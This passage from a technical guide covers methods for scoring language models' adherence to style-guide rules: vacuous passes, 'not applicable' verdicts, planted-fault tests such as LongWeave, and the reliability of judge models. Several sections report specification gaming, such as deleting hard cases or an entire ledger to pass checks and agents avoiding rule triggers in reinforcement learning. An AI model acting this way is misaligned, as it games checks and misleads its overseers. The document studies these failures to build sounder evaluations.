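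Triggering errors were likely when the condition was complicated, as in puzzles about family relationships where a rule might list six relatives in a chain. Execution errors were likely when the condition was simple but the conclusion was strange. The conclusions were strange because the researchers had replaced the correct ones with wrong ones, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. In a related experiment with true rules, GPT-4 Turbo solved 82.7% of the family puzzles when it received only the right rule, but 63.5% when it also received two irrelevant ones. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, but the experiment shows that irrelevant rules can make the right one harder to use.

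Suppose a guide requires the full name first, followed by the abbreviation in brackets. A model that leaves "WHO" unexplained may have made a triggering error, which means it didn't recognize that the rule applied. A model that writes "WHO (World Health Organization)" recognized that the rule applied but made an execution error. An example of the correct form might fix the execution error, while the triggering error may need a clearer statement of when the rule applies or a separate step for matching rules to the text. To tell these errors apart, an evaluator can give the model the same text twice, once with the whole guide and once with only the abbreviation rule. If the model follows the rule only when it is given alone, the model is able to apply it but probably fails to recognize that it applies when other rules are present.

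Mistakes about when a rule applies can also be one-sided. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as referees in a role-playing game. GPT-5.4 waived 21% of the dice rolls that the rules required, often after a player had tried to talk it out of them, but never called for an unnecessary one.

### Five situations and their verdicts

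TAG's matcher searches the source text for a rule's condition. *Harness-IF* uses what the agent did during its run to decide whether a rule applied. A check on rewriting has to look at both the source text and the rewrite, because the model can remove a condition that triggers a rule or create one.

| Situation | Example | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The source text does not meet the condition | Neither version has an abbreviation | Not applicable |
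| The rewrite deletes the condition | The source text has "CPO" and the rewrite does not | Followed if the rewrite gives the full name instead; broken if it drops the office altogether |
| The rewrite introduces the condition | The source text has "World Health Organization" and the rewrite has only "WHO" | Broken, but counted separately |
| Obeying would need missing information | The source text never says what "CPO" stands for | Not applicable, with a query to the author |
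| Two rules conflict | The guide bans semicolons and also bans changes to quotations, and a quotation contains a semicolon | Followed for the rule with priority; not applicable for the other |

A rewrite can delete the words that made a rule apply. If it replaces "CPO" with the office's full name, the reader loses nothing. If it leaves out the office altogether, each verdict has a drawback. "Followed" rewards the omission, "not applicable" lets the model avoid a difficult case, and "broken" reports a fault that a reader of the rewrite could not find. Sun, Xu and Li told their judge not to credit a rewrite that removed biased wording by dropping essential facts. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of models in online medical consultations, generally gives a failing mark when a case calls for a particular kind of plan and the model leaves it out. "Broken" is therefore reasonable if the rewrite was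 supposed to keep all the content. If the user asked for a summary, "not applicable" is fairer, because the model may have been right to leave the office out.

**Introduced conditions.** A scorer who decides which rules apply by looking only at the source text would miss the unexplained "WHO", because the model added it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of models that score other models' answers, removes rules in advance from questions they can't apply to, such as a rule about variable names for a question that involves no code. This works when the request determines whether a rule applies, but nobody can know in advance that a model will introduce an abbreviation. *TeleMedBench* handles a similar problem by judging unneeded medical recommendations separately and leaving them out of the pass rate, so every model's rate covers the same cases and the extra faults still appear in the results.

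**Missing information.** In the council's parking notice, the abbreviation rule was marked "broken" because the rewrite left "CPO" unexplained. That verdict is fair to the text, which an editor would have to fix before publication. It is harsh as a measure of the model, which could only have followed the rule by guessing what "CPO" stood for. A scorer who wants to measure the model can mark the rule as not applicable and record separately whether the model asked what the abbreviation meant.

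**Conflicting rules.** TAG flags a conflict only if following both rules would require incompatible edits. Spelling out an abbreviation may push a sentence over a 20-word limit, but those rules don't conflict, because the model can split the sentence. When rules do conflict, Karov and colleagues use the score from 1 to 10 to help decide which guideline comes first. But a rule can clearly apply and still be unimportant, so it is safer for the guide's owner to set the priorities. If the guide sets none, the scorer should report the conflict as a fault in the guide, because no rewrite could have followed both rules.

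### One set of rewrites, five scores

Suppose a model rewrites 100 texts, of which 20 contain an abbreviation that it must spell out. Each of the 20 gives the information needed to do so. The model spells out 12 of the abbreviations, deletes 5 along with the facts they belonged to, and leaves 3 bare. Its adherence rate depends on how the scorer treats the deletions and the other 80 texts:

| The 80 texts without an abbreviation | The 5 deletions | Calculation | Adherence rate |
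|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | Count as failures | (80 + 12) / 100 | 92% |
| Left out | Count as failures | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Count as failures | Count as failures | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Left out | Count as obeying | (12 + 5) / 20 | 85% |
| Left out | Left out | 12 / 15 | 80% |

The 92% mostly reflects how rare abbreviations are in these texts. A model that never spelled one out would still score 80%, and adding 900 texts without abbreviations would raise the tested model's score to 99.2%. The 12% is too low because it counts texts that needed no change as failures. A program could produce this score if it searched every rewrite for a full name followed by an abbreviation and recorded a failure whenever it found none.

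The 60% rate best measures how often the model followed the rule when it applied. Leaving out the deletions raises the rate to 80%, but it also lets the model improve its score by deleting difficult cases. If it had deleted the three bare abbreviations too, it would have scored 12 out of 12. Publishing the four counts (12, 5, 3 and 80) lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

Leaving out inapplicable cases works only if the judge can recognise them. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with lists of criteria, compared a judge model's "not applicable" verdicts with reference labels on 100 items. The judge excused 16 items, 10 of them wrongly, and missed 3 of the 9 that the reference labels marked as not applicable. If a judge wrongly excused the three bare abbreviations in the example, the adherence rate would rise from 60% to 71% (12 out of 17).

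### Vacuous passes

The 80 texts without an abbreviation are *vacuous passes* if they count as having followed the rule, because its condition never arose. The term comes from formal verification, in which engineers use a program to prove that a system meets a requirement in all its possible behaviours. A standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", written as

$$\varphi=\mathrm{AG}(\text{request}\rightarrow \mathrm{AF}\,\text{grant}).$$

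AG means "in every state the system can reach", and AF means "eventually, whatever path the system takes". A system that never makes a request satisfies the formula even if it cannot grant one. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites this kind of case to explain why a successful proof does not guarantee that a system does what its designers intended.

*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), a study of security checks for computer chips, gives the formal definition. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test a part, an engineer replaces it first with "true" and then with "false". If the system never makes a request, the formula holds even when "false" replaces "grant", so the grant makes no difference.

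The test also works on single cases. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out that a test run without a request passes no matter what the rule requires after a request. An editor can apply this to the abbreviation rule by replacing the required action with an impossible one, so that every rewrite with an abbreviation fails. Any rewrite that still passes does so vacuously, because it has no abbreviation. In the example, a checker that read only the rewrites would pass 97 of the 100 and fail the 3 with bare abbreviations. Under the impossible version, 85 would still pass: the 80 texts that never had an abbreviation and the 5 from which the model deleted one. So 85 of the 97 passes, or 88%, are no evidence of whether the model can spell out an abbreviation.

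Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found the same problem in programs that check whether a software agent has finished a task. For a task to repair a financial ledger, the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting everything. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on a known list, so a document citing an invented case from an unlisted report passed. Vale's pattern for abbreviations misses "EU" in much the same way.

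The researchers found 47 such checks in their own catalogue, all of which had passed review. They suggest that reviewers miss the fault because every line of the check is correct on its own. They fix this by first confirming that the thing to be checked still exists. The ledger check, for example, now looks for the original transactions. A style check needs a similar first step, or an empty rewrite will pass. For the parking notice, it could require the rewrite to mention the permit office by abbreviation or full name. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that too strict a requirement can reject legitimate work, such as a shorter text that the user asked for.

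*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies vacuity, which occurs when a rule is satisfied only because its condition never arises, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into a hole. If it stepped on an activation square, it also had to visit a reset square later. One route used both squares and another avoided the activation square. Both routes reached the goal in eight moves and satisfied every rule, but only the first showed that the agent could obey the reset rule.

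Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a reward only for satisfying all the rules, and 44 of them satisfied the reset rule vacuously (by never triggering it) more often than the average for similarly successful agents. In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that required a maintenance visit, so the results could not show whether any of them would have made one. A rewriting model could learn similar avoidance if its training score included vacuous passes, because deleting an abbreviation would score as well as spelling it out.

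Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the condition to occur. For a style guide, an evaluator can do this by writing source texts so that every rule applies, as in one test of Associated Press style.

### Lists that contain only violations

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models on 600 business queries. The models had to follow one of five sets of instructions, such as those for an IT support agent. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, also judged the answers. Violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 1.1 to 2.2 per answer. Newer models have since replaced both.

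The prompt told the judge not to penalise a model for rules that did not apply to a query, but the required output listed only violated rules. If a rule is missing from the list, the model may have followed it, the rule may not have applied, or the judge may have overlooked a violation.

The instructions for the IT support agent forbid acronyms without a brief explanation. Under this scoring, a model that uses ten acronyms and explains them all has no violations, and neither does a model that uses none. A model that explains nine out of ten has one violation, so it scores worse than the model that used none. The company may prefer an answer without acronyms, but the count doesn't show whether a model can explain them. The earlier set of 100 rewrites would appear only as "three violations", so readers could not work out the 60%.

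The totals still allow a rough comparison of the models, because every model received the same queries, and the query determines whether many of the rules apply. Other rules, such as the acronym rule, depend on the answer, so a model that writes short answers has fewer chances to break them. Asking the judge for one of the three verdicts on every rule, as *RAG in a Trenchcoat* did, would require more output but would show how often each rule applied to each model's answers.

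### How many texts a rare rule needs

Once the scorer leaves out the inapplicable texts, few may remain. If a model followed a rule in $k$ of $n$ applicable texts, so that $\hat p=k/n$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true adherence rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 12 out of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the model might follow the rule most of the time or less than half the time. Counting the vacuous passes would hide this uncertainty. The score would become 92 out of 100, and the interval would narrow to between 85% and 96%, because 80 texts that never tested the rule would count as evidence.

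With 120 successes in 200 applicable texts, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. If one text in five contains an abbreviation, an evaluator would need about 1,000 ordinary texts to find 200 that do, and about 20,000 for a rule that applies to one text in a hundred. A perfect record on a rare rule can still leave a wide interval, such as 57% to 100% if the model followed the rule in all five texts it applied to.

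Searching for texts that meet the condition takes less work than collecting ordinary texts and hoping that enough of them do. The result describes how the model handles texts with abbreviations, and counting abbreviations in a separate sample of ordinary texts can show how often they occur. Running the same 20 texts ten times each would not give 200 independent cases, because a model is likely to have trouble with the same texts each time.

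A Wilson interval allows only for chance, and it can be misleading if the test cases are too much alike. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, they tried them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the checks accepted none. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the rate of such errors was 1.8%. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of it.

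## Testing Associated Press style with sentences that break its rules

An evaluator who needs many test cases for a rarely used rule can write them instead of searching for them. If a guide requires small numbers in words, for example, the evaluator can give a model "7 apples" and see whether it writes "seven apples". *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models this way on the style guide of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. One of its seven long writing tasks asks for a news article in AP style.

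### Turning flawed statements into an article

To build the task, the researchers had GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, invent news topics and write pairs of statements about each. One statement breaks an AP rule, and the other gives the same fact in the correct form. The rules fall into ten categories, each with examples:

| Category | Flawed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | I have 7 apples. | I have seven apples. |
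| Punctuation | Red, white, and blue. | Red, white and blue. |
| Dates and times | It starts at 8:00 p.m. | It starts at 8 p.m. |
| Addresses and locations | 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue | 1600 Pennsylvania Ave. |
| Titles and positions | The policeman arrived. | The police officer arrived. |
| Media references | I read the New York Times today. | I read The New York Times today. |
| Capitalization | We went to the East last year. | We went east last year. |
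| Technical terms | I sent an E-mail. | I sent an email. |
| Clarity and brevity | The aforementioned individual arrived at the location. | The person arrived at the site. |
| Overall consistency | "seven" and "8" in one text | One number format throughout |

The tested model's prompt contains the topic, a target length, the AP rules with short examples, and the flawed statements, but not the corrected ones. The model has to write an article that includes every statement in corrected form. In a published sample, the topic is a fictional country that plants glowing trees, and the model has to fit 20 statements into about 1,024 words.

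The sample prompt groups the statements by the kind of rule they break, with ten under clarity and ten under punctuation. The grouping helps the model notice that a rule applies, so the task mainly tests whether it can make the correction.

### Finding a statement before judging it

The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, receives the article, the rules for one category, and a list of that category's statements. For each statement, the list gives the flawed version, why it is wrong, and the correct version. The judge looks for each statement in the article, in the same or equivalent words. If it finds a match, it copies out the passage and decides whether it follows the rule.

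The sample article shows why these are separate questions. It contains one flawed statement word for word, including the comma that wrongly joins two sentences: "deep-sea organisms, these proteins allow trees to glow softly at night". The statement is present but breaks the rule. A judge that only looked for the correct version would answer "no" here, and would also answer "no" if the model had left the statement out. An editor could not tell from that answer whether the model had omitted the statement or failed to fix the comma.

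### Combining coverage and style

The first answer gives a coverage rate $C$, the share of required statements that appear in the article. The second gives a style score $S$. Xiao and colleagues combine them with the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so perfect style cannot make up for very low coverage. Suppose an article must include 25 statements, and the style score is the share of the included statements that are correct:

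| Invented article | Coverage | Style | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Present and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all 25, 9 of them correct | 100% | 36% | 68% | 53% | 36% |
| Includes 15, 9 of them correct | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Includes the 5 easiest, all correct | 20% | 100% | 60% | 33% | 20% |

The last two articles have the same ordinary average, but the one that keeps only five easy statements has a much lower harmonic mean. It would have ranked first if the articles were scored only on style.

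The protection is incomplete, however. The first two articles each contain nine correct statements, but the second scores higher because it leaves out ten that the model would have got wrong. Multiplying coverage by style removes this advantage because the product, shown in the last column, is the share of all required statements that are both present and correct.

### Scores of models from 2025 and earlier

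Each model wrote 200 articles at each of four target lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Xiao and colleagues published the news scores only as an average over the four lengths. Their scores for each length are averages over all seven tasks, which include repairing code and writing biographies.

| Model | News task, all lengths | All tasks, 1,000 tokens | All tasks, 2,000 | All tasks, 4,000 | All tasks, 8,000 |
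|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.8 | 51.7 | 48.7 | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.6 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 29.0 | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| o3-mini | 24.2 | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 27.1 | 20.3 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Nobody appears to have published newer scores for the news task.

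Even the best news score is low. If the style score counts only included statements, an article that scores 31.8 has between 10% and 19% of its statements both present and correct. The combined score doesn't show whether the models mostly left statements out or mostly copied the faults, but both probably happened. The number of statements grows with the target length, and GPT-4o's outputs averaged 948 tokens when the prompt asked for 8,000, far too few to include every statement. In a separate analysis of 1,400 outputs by Qwen3-32B on all seven tasks, the most common failure, at 30% of the total, was doing the easy parts of a prompt and ignoring the harder requirements.

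Small differences between the models' scores mean little here. The model with the highest news score was also the judge, and Llama 3.1 8B's news score ranged from 10.4 to 28.9 depending on which model judged it.

### When the planted fault is missing or wrong

When faults are planted in the text, every rule under test should apply, so a model doesn't pass a rule just because there was nothing to correct. Planting faults also produces many cases quickly, since 200 articles like the sample would contain 4,000 statements. And the judge can compare each passage with a known answer instead of relying on its own knowledge of AP style.

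These advantages depend on each statement containing the fault it is meant to test. The first punctuation statement in the sample, which begins "The nation of Aurora unveiled its BioLumina Forest Initiative" and goes on to describe the project, has no obvious punctuation fault, so a model could pass by copying it. Five of the other nine join two sentences with a comma, a mistake that isn't covered by the punctuation rules in the prompt.

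In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) made training data for their translation models by having a language model write texts that broke given rules, such as writing dates as MM/DD/YYYY. They kept a text only if the model confirmed that it broke every rule. Each rule also came with a pattern search that could check the corrected version.

The answer key can be wrong too. LongWeave's rules mark "Nashville, Tennessee" as incorrect and "Nashville, Tenn." as correct. But the AP has spelled out state names in the body of its stories since May 2014, and it used "Nashville, Tennessee" as an example when it announced the change. *LongWeave* cites the 1998 edition of the Stylebook, although its rules also cover the word "iPhone", which postdates that edition. The 58th edition came out in May 2026, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). Another of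 LongWeave's rules allows a capital after a colon only for a proper noun or a complete sentence, yet it gives "The following: Rules." as an example of correct usage.

A model that follows the current Stylebook can therefore lose marks. The score still measures whether the model followed the rules in its prompt, but because some of those rules are outdated, it is a poor guide to whether a newspaper could print the result. A newspaper that adopts the method should have an editor check the answer key against the current edition.

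### Faults outside the list

The sample's 20 statements total about 420 words, so the model writes roughly 600 words of a 1,024-word article itself. The judge doesn't check those 600 words, so a model could break AP rules throughout them without losing a mark. The judge checks even the planted statements only partially. For example, one of the clarity statements has a comma before the final "and" in a list, which the punctuation rules forbid, but the judge checks that statement only for clarity, so the model can leave the comma in without penalty.

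Planted faults may also be easier to fix than real ones. They are listed under a heading that names the kind of mistake, whereas the faults in a reporter's draft are unmarked and several may occur in one sentence. Some planted faults may also be rare in real drafts. For example, few reporters will need to write "All 7's rolled", which is one of LongWeave's examples. To estimate how a model would do on real drafts, an editor could count how often each kind of fault occurs in a sample of them and weight the test results by those frequencies.

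LongWeave does not deliberately include correct statements to see whether a model leaves them alone. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) describes a newer test in which models check manuscripts against a journal's rules. One manuscript has 40 violations and six passages that look like violations but follow the rules. Another is exempt from five rules because of its category, so a model that reports a breach of one of them has raised a false alarm. The researchers also ran a short program on the same items, which helps show where a language model is needed. Their models only had to report violations, but an editor could use the same kinds of passages to test rewriting.

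### Judging translations against a client's guide

Companies' style guides seldom come with an answer key, so researchers have measured adherence to them in other ways. *Automated Information Extraction and Template Filling from Client Style Guides* (Graça, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) studied guides that clients send to the translation company TransPerfect. GPT-4o extracted the rules from each guide and arranged them under headings such as tone and formality. The arranged rules became a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions for the translation model.

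A researcher corrected these prompts before use, adding 12 missing rules on average and deleting four that were unnecessary or too general. GPT-4o captured general conventions well but often missed the client's exceptions, which a translating model is least likely to follow unless the prompt states them. An evaluator should therefore check the extracted rules first, to avoid mistaking a rule missing from the prompt for one the model failed to follow.

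Two models, TowerZen 9B and Tower+ 72B, then translated descriptions of 28 products into seven languages. For each language, one annotator chose the translation that followed the guide better, or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. The annotators rated translation quality separately, from 1 to 5.

| Language | Equally good | Equally bad | TowerZen better | Tower+ better | Quality, TowerZen | Quality, Tower+ |
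|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 3.28 | 3.60 |
| German | 1 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 2.78 | 2.96 |
| Korean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 21 | 2.57 | 3.14 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 3.36 | 3.18 |
| Polish | 11 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| Danish | 22 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Japanese | 18 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| **All** | 60 | 36 | 39 | 61 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Graça and colleagues count both wins and "equally good" cases as positive results, which gives about 50% for TowerZen and 62% for Tower+. Like the preferences of Saab's writers, these figures don't measure how often the models followed the style guide, and a translation rated "equally good" can still break its rules. The Japanese annotator chose "equally good" for 18 of the 28 products, yet the Japanese translations repeatedly broke the rules on trademarks and measurements. In several languages, the models translated product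 names that they should have kept, or gave measurements in both foreign and local units instead of only local ones.

The table also shows why the annotators rated quality separately from adherence. Danish has the most "equally good" verdicts on adherence but the lowest quality scores, while Spanish has the most "equally bad" verdicts but fairly good quality. Some of these differences may come from the annotators, since each language had only one. Both models received the guide, so the study doesn't show how much the guide improved their translations.

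An expert's broad grades don't show how often a model follows a style guide either. In *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a copyeditor scored 25 rewrites of guidance from Historic England, the public body that looks after England's historic places. For style and tone, ChatGPT's rewrites averaged 3.81 and those by another tool, HAZEL, 3.80.

### Restoring damaged text at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, planted faults on a much larger scale, mainly to train a model. *Moving Beyond the Style-Guide* (Ben-Harush and Standerfer, 2025) describes Onoma, a system that rewrites text in AWS style. The researchers added faults to published AWS documents. One program changed "January 15, 2025" to "15/01/25", and another replaced approved terms with words on AWS's "Do Not Use" list. A language model also rewrote passages in other styles, such as storytelling.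 The researchers then trained Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on about a million pairs of texts to turn the altered versions back into the originals. They included some unaltered texts so the model would learn to leave correct writing alone.

Another program changed "5 instances" to "five instances", which breaks AWS style but is correct in AP style. Evaluators therefore need to check faults planted for one guide before using them to test another.

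The researchers tested Onoma by giving Claude 3 a damaged text, the original, and two rewrites, one by Onoma and one by Flan-T5 without the extra training. Claude 3 scored how closely each rewrite matched the style of the original, from 0 for completely different to 1 for a perfect match. Onoma averaged 83% and the base Flan-T5 23%. The researchers prompted the base model for text "similar to AWS content" but gave it none of the guide's rules. The gap shows that the training helped, but a model with the guide in its prompt would have been a stronger baseline. Newer models have replaced both Flan-T5 and Claude 3.

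Onoma's 83% measures resemblance to the original, not the share of rules the model followed. A rewrite that restored everything except one banned term could score close to 1, and one that fixed every fault in different but acceptable words could lose points. Ben-Harush and Standerfer could have measured adherence more directly, because their programs planted many of the faults and could have recorded each one. They could then have calculated an adherence rate for each rule by counting how many of the altered dates and banned terms Onoma repaired, using ordinary code for most of the counting.

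## How far a judge model's verdict on a rule can be trusted

Ordinary code could have counted most of Onoma's repairs, but it can't check whether a rewrite kept a neutral tone or made up the full name of an office. For rules like these, evaluators use a judge model, and the model's mistakes affect the adherence rate.

### What the judge gets to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests how these mistakes depend on what the judge is given. It compares the same judge with and without the material that a text had to respect, such as the passages the text drew on, using seven public datasets. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

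In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it reported the error.

To separate the effects of different inputs, the researchers used 166 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of assistants' answers in which people have marked the errors. They gave the judge every combination of three inputs: the question, the source passages, and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error. They averaged each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Seeing the source accounted for the whole gain in detected errors, raising recall by 0.322, or about 32 more of every 100 errors.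 Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Seeing the question neither raised recall nor reduced false alarms.

The 0.322 figure comes from one run with one judge on one dataset. It was calculated after the original prediction, which also covered the type of checker, had failed. It also depends on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. In a related test on 400 answers, the judge found 65% of errors without the source and 91% with it when matches were decided this way. Comparing quoted words instead gave 95% and 92%, but that method credited the judge for quoting a faulty passage even if the complaint was about something else.

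Another of their tests, which needed no matching, used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on the two kinds of claim, so guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Without the document, the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did hardly any better than the cheapest, though it cost at least ten times as much.

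Kumar and colleagues also numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point. Having to cite a sentence may discourage complaints that rest on a general impression.

### Judging a rewrite without its source text

A judge that saw only the rewrite of the council's parking notice could check sentence length and the active voice. It could not detect that the model had dropped the warning about late applications or added the word "only". If the model had expanded "CPO" to "Central Permit Office", the judge could not have determined whether the name came from the council. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the evidence is in the source text.

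Requiring the judge to cite evidence needs some adapting for rewrites. If a rewrite drops a warning, the judge can cite the source sentence that contained it, but an invented name has no source sentence to cite, so the judge needs the option of answering "no support found". For rules about wording, the judge can quote the offending words from the rewrite, and a program can confirm that they are there.

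Giving a judge model the source text does not help it check every rule. Across 49 categories of error, Kumar and colleagues found that recall rose by an average of 21 points where the evidence was entirely outside the judged text, and fell by an average of 10 points where it was entirely inside. The drop may come largely from two translation datasets, but an evaluator could still reasonably show the source text only for rules that depend on it.

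Showing the judge a reference answer can make its verdicts less accurate. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. That rose to 70% when it also saw a good human-written summary, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer. Most texts have many acceptable rewrites, so an editor's version can mislead a judge. LongWeave's corrected statements are safer references because each differs from the flawed version in one known respect.

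The judge also needs the style guide. In a further experiment, models revised their own answers in response to a judge's complaints, and a program counted how many of the original instructions the revised answers followed. The judge received the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording. Acting on its complaints reduced compliance with the instructions by eight percentage points. An evaluator would create the same situation by giving the judge only the request to rewrite a notice and leaving the style guide in the rewriting model's system prompt.

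### A judge and a program on the same answers

A judge model can pass a text that breaks the rules even when it has been given all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* compared GPT-4o's verdicts with a program's on answers to the same prompts, which contained instructions that code can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows the share of answers that passed every rule under each method. Its last column follows from the other two, because even if the judge passed every answer that the program passed, its remaining passes must have gone to answers that the program failed.

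| Instructions per prompt | Pass rate, program | Pass rate, judge | Failing answers that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | At least 57% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | At least 56% |

The judge's overestimate grew from 24 to 44 points, but the minimum share of failing answers that it accepted hardly changed. There were more failing answers to accept with ten instructions. The program's figures match those published for GPT-4o's own answers, so the model was probably judging its own answers. Those answers broke about 1.5 of the ten instructions on average, or about two per failing answer. To pass a failing answer, the judge had to miss every violation in it.

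The study does not break down the judge's mistakes by rule, but rules that require counting are the most likely cause. GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was the only instruction. It succeeded only 62% of the time when it had to use a particular letter a set number of times, and 73% when the instruction concerned the number of sentences. Many of the violations the judge had to find would therefore have been wrong counts. To find them, the judge would have to count correctly itself, which is hard for letters because a language model receives text as tokens, not as single letters.

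The program may have caused a small part of the gap. Its check for bullet points counts every line that begins with a hyphen, including a divider made of three hyphens, so it could fail an answer with the right number of bullets. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of excessive literalness with bold text. But correcting a pattern like this is much easier than teaching a judge to count, so evaluators should use code for counting.

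### Finding the governing rule

A judge that receives a whole guide can also go wrong by applying the wrong rule to a passage. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, tested this on 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. They created violations by changing some of the guidelines that the simulated agent followed, then gave the judge the original guidelines. For each of the agent's replies, the judge had to identify the guideline that applied and decide whether the reply violated it. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

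The table gives each judge's lowest and highest score across the three industries. For a compliant reply, the judge had to name the right guideline and report no violation, but for a violating reply it only had to report a violation. A conversation counted as correct if the judge got both the guideline and the verdict right for every reply.

| Judge | Compliant replies | Violating replies | Whole conversations |
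|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

Newer models have since replaced the large ones. The low scores for whole conversations partly reflect their length. A judge that assesses 93% of replies correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, would get every reply right in a 17-reply conversation only 29% of the time. The violations were also hard to detect by design, because the researchers kept a change to the guidelines only if it produced a violation that another judge model had missed.

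Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved greatly after training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations and then detected more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. However, the same process generated both the training examples and the test, so the model may have learned to recognise the kind of violations that process produces. Publishers would have to test such a judge on their own texts.

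Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand. The most common mistake was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of its errors on compliant replies and 70% on violating ones. Otherwise, it tended to be too strict with compliant replies, for example by requiring exact wording when the guideline did not, and too lenient with violations. In one case, a guideline required the agent to transfer a customer with a damaged wheelchair to a human agent or a claims process. The agent handled the claim itself, and GPT-5 judged this close enough to count as compliant.

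In another case, GPT-5 faulted a reply under a guideline that did not apply. The guideline required the agent to recommend the emergency services or a crisis line if an insurance customer expressed an intention to self-harm. A customer with no such intention asked how to reach the emergency services in future, and the agent included a crisis line number in its answer. GPT-5 correctly observed that the guideline's condition was not met, but it treated the number as a violation even though the guideline did not forbid giving it in other situations.

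A judge could make the same mistake with a style guide that requires abbreviated month names in tables. If a rewrite abbreviates "September" in a sentence, the table rule does not apply, and only a separate rule about running text could make the abbreviation wrong. Asking the judge whether the rule's condition holds before asking whether the rewrite did what the rule requires lets it answer "not applicable".

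### Comparing judges with people

Yang and colleagues generated most of their correct answers automatically. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people mark most of the 6,011 answers, requirement by requirement, and used programs where these were available. The answers came from 16 models, and 74.6% of the verdicts were "followed". A separate group of people then marked the same requirements to show how well a careful person does.

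The researchers scored followed and violated requirements separately with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Judge | F1, followed requirements | F1, violated requirements |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

The scores for followed requirements are less impressive than they look, because a judge that marked everything as followed would score about 0.85 on them and zero on the violations. Qwen2.5-72B scored no higher than that on followed requirements and found few violations. LongWeave also used this model as its judge, but made the task easier by telling it what each fault was and how to correct it.

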